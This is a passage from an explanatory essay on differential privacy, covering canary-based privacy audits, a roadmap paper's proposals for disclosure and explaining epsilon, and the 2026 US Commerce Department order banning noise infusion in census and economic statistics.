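Auditors used to train many models, some with a given record and some without, which is impractical when each model costs millions to train. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues published a method that needs only one training run. The auditor creates many artificial test records, known as canaries, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were in the training data. At ε = 1, the auditor can expect to get at most 73% of the guesses right. If the auditor gets 90%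 of a very large number of guesses right, ε must be at least about ln 9, or 2.2.

Later work has raised the floors that such audits can establish. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designs canaries that leave a stronger trace in image models. With a 2024 version of the one-run method, these canaries gave floors several times higher than earlier canaries did. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the trace. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to audit without a special training run.

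According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), canaries made of strange text leave the clearest trace in a language model and so give a better idea of the worst case, while canaries that resemble the real data may do more to reassure people that records like theirs are safe. In the paper, a model generates canaries automatically by choosing less likely words than usual. The paper also introduces a way to audit synthetic data written by a fine-tuned model.

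Google's researchers ran a simpler test on VaultGemma, giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some. This is encouraging, but a different attack might succeed, and this test would miss any leak that didn't involve near-exact copying.

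Cummings and colleagues also wanted audits to examine code, since a test of the finished model can miss a bug. In 2026, Cebere and colleagues audited the code of 12 libraries. In October 2026, Google Research announced a system for training models on data from many people's devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

Audits therefore need much less computation now and are somewhat more informative, but it is still unclear whether an organisation could rely on one to choose ε or to leave part of a system without DP, which was the paper's main question about them. An audit gives only a floor on privacy loss, so a high result can show that a system is unsafe, but even a very low one cannot show that it is safe. There is also no general rule for adding up the results of separate audits, which is a problem for companies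 that retrain their models every day. Even deleting one person's record can make another person's easier to detect, so an audit may be out of date as soon as the training data changes.

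## What does it ask of companies and governments, and how has it been received?

In the last part of "Advancing Differential Privacy", Cummings and colleagues ask companies to disclose how strong their privacy protection is and to give people choices about it. They also ask researchers to help lawyers, executives and regulators. These requests form a policy agenda, although Cummings and colleagues say they do not focus on policy. The agenda is cautious, since it proposes no law and recommends no value of ε.

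### What people think they are promised

Companies tend to describe DP to the public as "the gold standard" or as a method that "injects statistical noise". Cummings and colleagues object that these phrases apply equally to the local and central models. The difference matters to people because only the local model keeps their true answers from the company.

The roadmap relies on user studies. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) found that people care about the kinds of leak that DP prevents and are more willing to share data when those leaks are less likely. They also found that the descriptions then in use gave people haphazard and often wrong expectations about which leaks a system would prevent, under both the central and local models. The roadmap reports only the direction of these results, with no sample sizes, so it doesn't show how much a better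 description would change what people share.

Explaining ε is harder still. People can't tell how strong the protection is if they hear only that a system uses DP, and a bare "ε = 1" means nothing to most of them. Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three explanations in 2023. Two compared the odds of an outcome with and without the person's data, and one showed examples of the noisy results a system might produce. The odds-based explanations worked better than the examples and existing descriptions that left out ε.

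An explanation based on odds gives patients figures they can weigh without knowing what e^ε means. A hospital releasing statistics at ε = 1 might tell a patient: "If you stay out of the data, 27 of 100 possible releases would lead a snooper to think you have the diagnosis. If you take part, at most 73 would." At ε = 5, the first figure could be fewer than 1 in 100 and the second more than 99.

### Disclosure, labels and choices

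Cummings and colleagues want organisations to publish ε along with the other details that determine the protection. They suggest a label like the nutrition label on food, listing the model (local or central), the algorithm, ε and δ, and how privacy losses add up over repeated use. They also point to the "Epsilon registry", which Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed in 2019 as a public record of such choices.

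A label needs this much detail because two systems with the same total ε can protect people very differently. The paper contrasts one use of randomised response at ε = 10 with ten uses of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise at ε = 1 each, which also add up to 10. In the first system, a person's reported yes-or-no answer is false only about once in 22,000 times, so anyone who sees it can be almost certain of the truth. In the second, suppose the noise is added to a count and δ is one in a million for each release. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 4.2, and averaging the ten releases reduces it to about 1.3. An observer who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a particular person is in the count will then guess right only about 65% of the time.

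"Advancing Differential Privacy" would give people choices that go beyond a label. Users might pick the ε that applies to their data, choose between the local and central models, or refuse collection and still use the service. Companies might also pay people for their privacy loss. All of this depends on explanations that people understand, which the authors describe as a critical unsolved challenge.

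### Advice for each profession

According to the paper, engineers need expert-checked libraries and a visual tool that shows how privacy and accuracy change with ε. Analysts choosing between datasets want a summary of each, but every summary drawn from private data uses some of the privacy budget. The data curators who control access can use less of the budget by producing one private summary and giving everyone the same copy, but it has to be detailed enough to show an analyst whether the dataset is useful.

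Cummings and colleagues think the phrase "privacy-accuracy trade-off" may put executives off DP, because it implies that DP must harm the figures by which they judge the business. They suggest that researchers talk instead about users' trust, protection against attacks and data that an organisation could not otherwise use. They concede that, with few exceptions, companies don't compete on privacy, so this pitch depends on customers asking for privacy.

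That advice is risky because an executive who hears mainly about the benefits will not learn about the noise until analysts complain about negative counts.

Lawyers have to decide yes or no whether a system complies with the law, but ε is a continuous scale. If a regulator allowed ε up to 2, a release at 1.9 would be lawful and one at 2.1 would not, although an observer who started out 50% certain could reach 87% certainty with the first and 89% with the second. Two lawful releases at ε = 2 could together take the same observer to 98%. The regulator would therefore have to say whether the limit applies to each release or to a person's total, and over what period.

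Rules about removing names are easier to apply than US census law, because an auditor can check whether the names are gone. The census law makes it a crime to publish anything from which a particular person's data can be identified. Every useful release at an ε above zero gives an observer some hint about individuals, and there is no mathematical way to decide how strong a hint must be to count as identification. Cummings and colleagues cite scholarship arguing that DP satisfies particular privacy laws, but lawyers also face rules that differ by place and industry.

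Policymakers could settle some of this, but the authors admit that specialists have given them no consistent guidance on choosing ε. The authors urge researchers to write white papers, teach regulators and answer official consultations. Rachel Cummings and five other researchers answered one such consultation in early 2024, with a comment to NIST on the meaning of ε.

### When DP answers the wrong question

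Cummings also extended the agenda with Jayshree Sarathy, who had studied how data analysts cope with DP. In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2024) write mainly about policy inside organisations. Their starting point is less favourable to DP than the roadmap's, because they ask whether an organisation should use it at all.

They argue that DP builds in a view of privacy that many people don't share. Its guarantee concerns the extra risk a person takes on by being in the data, but other people may care about the total risk, whatever its source. For example, analysts can use census totals to infer a person's race from their surname. DP specialists would usually say that this doesn't violate privacy, since the link between surnames and race is a fact about the population, but the person whose race was guessed may disagree.

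DP also guards against an attacker who knows everything except one record. Cummings and Sarathy report that users of DP data have called this unrealistic and would prefer protection against more likely attackers, with less noise. Specialists reply that nobody can predict what data attackers will have in ten years. That is a good reason to be careful with permanent records such as a census, but a weaker one for figures that stop being sensitive within months.

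The hardest case in "Advancing Differential Privacy" is a company that shares statistics about its users' health with insurers. Differential privacy could hide each user's contribution, but the insurers could still use the statistics in ways that harm those users. The company first has to decide whether to share the statistics with insurers at all, and choosing a value for ε, the limit on privacy loss, doesn't help with that decision.

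The roadmap acknowledges that DP covers only part of privacy. Cummings and Sarathy draw the more practical conclusion that some organisations should use something else. They write that if public data need a method that is simple to explain, DP may be the wrong choice until better explanations exist. They find research on communication promising, but say work on trust and governance is at a very early stage.

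### The ban on noise in US official statistics

Two years after the paper was published, the US government rejected differential privacy for its largest statistical agency in an order dated 4 June 2026. The order doesn't mention the paper, and the dispute behind it is older than the paper, but the order still tests the paper's assumptions about how institutions make decisions.

The Census Bureau mainly protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses by swapping, which exchanges details between similar households. It then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables, and it adopted DP for the 2020 census. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, but it added noise to the detailed figures used to draw voting districts. According to Georgetown CCF's *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026),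 Alabama sued in March 2021 to block the use of DP in those detailed figures, and 16 other states supported the suit. The bureau still published the figures with noise.

The Department of Commerce order, DAO 216-26, covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the national accounts. It makes "coarsening" the preferred protection, which means rounding figures, giving ranges or using broader groups. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order bans adding noise to figures: "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." It leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the agencies must still protect people but have fewer methods for doing so.

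The official reason is accuracy. The Census Bureau explained in August that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics, and called the order a positive shift. Supporters also find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*

Damien Desfontaines, who co-wrote the roadmap, disputes the comparison behind this reasoning in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. He argues that the bureau chose DP because it kept the statistics more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack. The figures did become less accurate than in 2010, but the earlier figures had also contained deliberate errors, and DP made the errors visible enough that demographers could no longer ignore them.

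Rounding also introduces errors, and they can be larger than those from added noise. Suppose 100 towns each have four cases of a disease and the agency rounds each count to the nearest ten. Every published count is zero, so the counts add up to zero instead of 400. If the agency instead added Laplace noise to each count at ε = 1, the sum would usually be within about 28 of 400. The agency could round and publish a separate total for all the towns, but each extra total gives an attacker another figure to use.

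*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post also signed by other researchers, shows how such totals can undo the protection. In its example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned. The agency groups the businesses so that no total covers only one of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the breweries and bottlers have 65 employees in brewing, 45 in South Bend and 60 in publicly owned firms. The brewing and public-ownership totals add up to 125, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and South Bend's two businesses once each. Subtracting South Bend's 45 leaves 80, so North Bend's brewery has exactly 40 employees. If each total were rounded to the nearest ten, which the order allows, a reader could still tell that the figure is between 33 and 47. An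 agency can search for such combinations and withhold some of the totals, but real tables contain far more combinations, and somebody may need the figures it withholds.

Dwork and the other signatories also say that the motive was political and that the department bypassed legally required procedures. They cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, that DP would make it impossible to establish individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that John Abowd, the bureau's lead scientist during the 2020 census, considers this the true reason for the order. The complaint proves that an influential group wanted DP gone for this reason, but not that the department acted for the same reason, and the order doesn't mention citizenship.

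Whatever the motive, the episode is awkward for the roadmap. Cummings and colleagues expected policymakers to struggle over which ε to allow, and they thought demonstrations of risk, better tools and clearer explanations could reduce reluctance. The Census Bureau had its own experts, had reconstructed records from its own tables, and was already using a system, but its parent department banned noise with one order. The BEA was "poised" to adopt noise and switched to aggregation and rounding because of the ban.

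One of the paper's predictions held up better. The authors had warned that decision-makers would take "privacy-accuracy trade-off" to mean worse data, and the department cited accuracy when it banned noise. Publishing the details of the noise, as the roadmap recommends, probably made this objection easier to raise. But publication can't fully explain the ban, since the ban also covers swapping, which had drawn much less attention.

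### What has happened to the data

The effects so far vary a great deal between products. The table gives the position that the Census Bureau set out in August 2026.

| Product | Under the order |
|---|---|
| Most economic indicators | Unaffected, because the bureau already protects them by withholding figures |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to withholding figures |
| County Business Patterns | Used noise in the past; the bureau is looking for alternatives |
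| Job statistics built from state records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties update them |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| 2030 census | Trial data for public comment in mid-2027 |

The ban has other gaps. Outside researchers working in the bureau's secure data centres may still use noise in their publications, and staff may use it in working papers, if they add a disclaimer. The bureau can also build new tables from internal records that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more, so some figures published under the ban may still rest on altered records.

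The clearest disruption is to the American Community Survey, a yearly survey of topics such as income, housing and education. In August the Census Bureau left the release date of the survey's one-year estimates open while it assessed the order's impact. It then scheduled them for 29 October 2026, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous edition, which was due on 11 September 2025. The one-year estimates cover places with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter set of figures for places above 20,000.

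Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which coarsening is likely to harm most. APDU, an association of data users, notes in its briefing *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. It warns that a school planner who needs the number of children at each age may get only five-year or ten-year age groups. It adds that even critics of the noise in the 2020 census have expressed deep concern about the order.

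On 4 December 2026, the Census Bureau said it was working toward releasing the next five-year estimates in January 2027. It had set the previous release for 29 January 2026, so the new date doesn't clearly signal a delay. The bureau promised details and guidance with the estimates, so data users don't yet know how much data on small places they will lose. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) points out that a new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census. By then, though, the bureau would have spent years preparing to use other methods.
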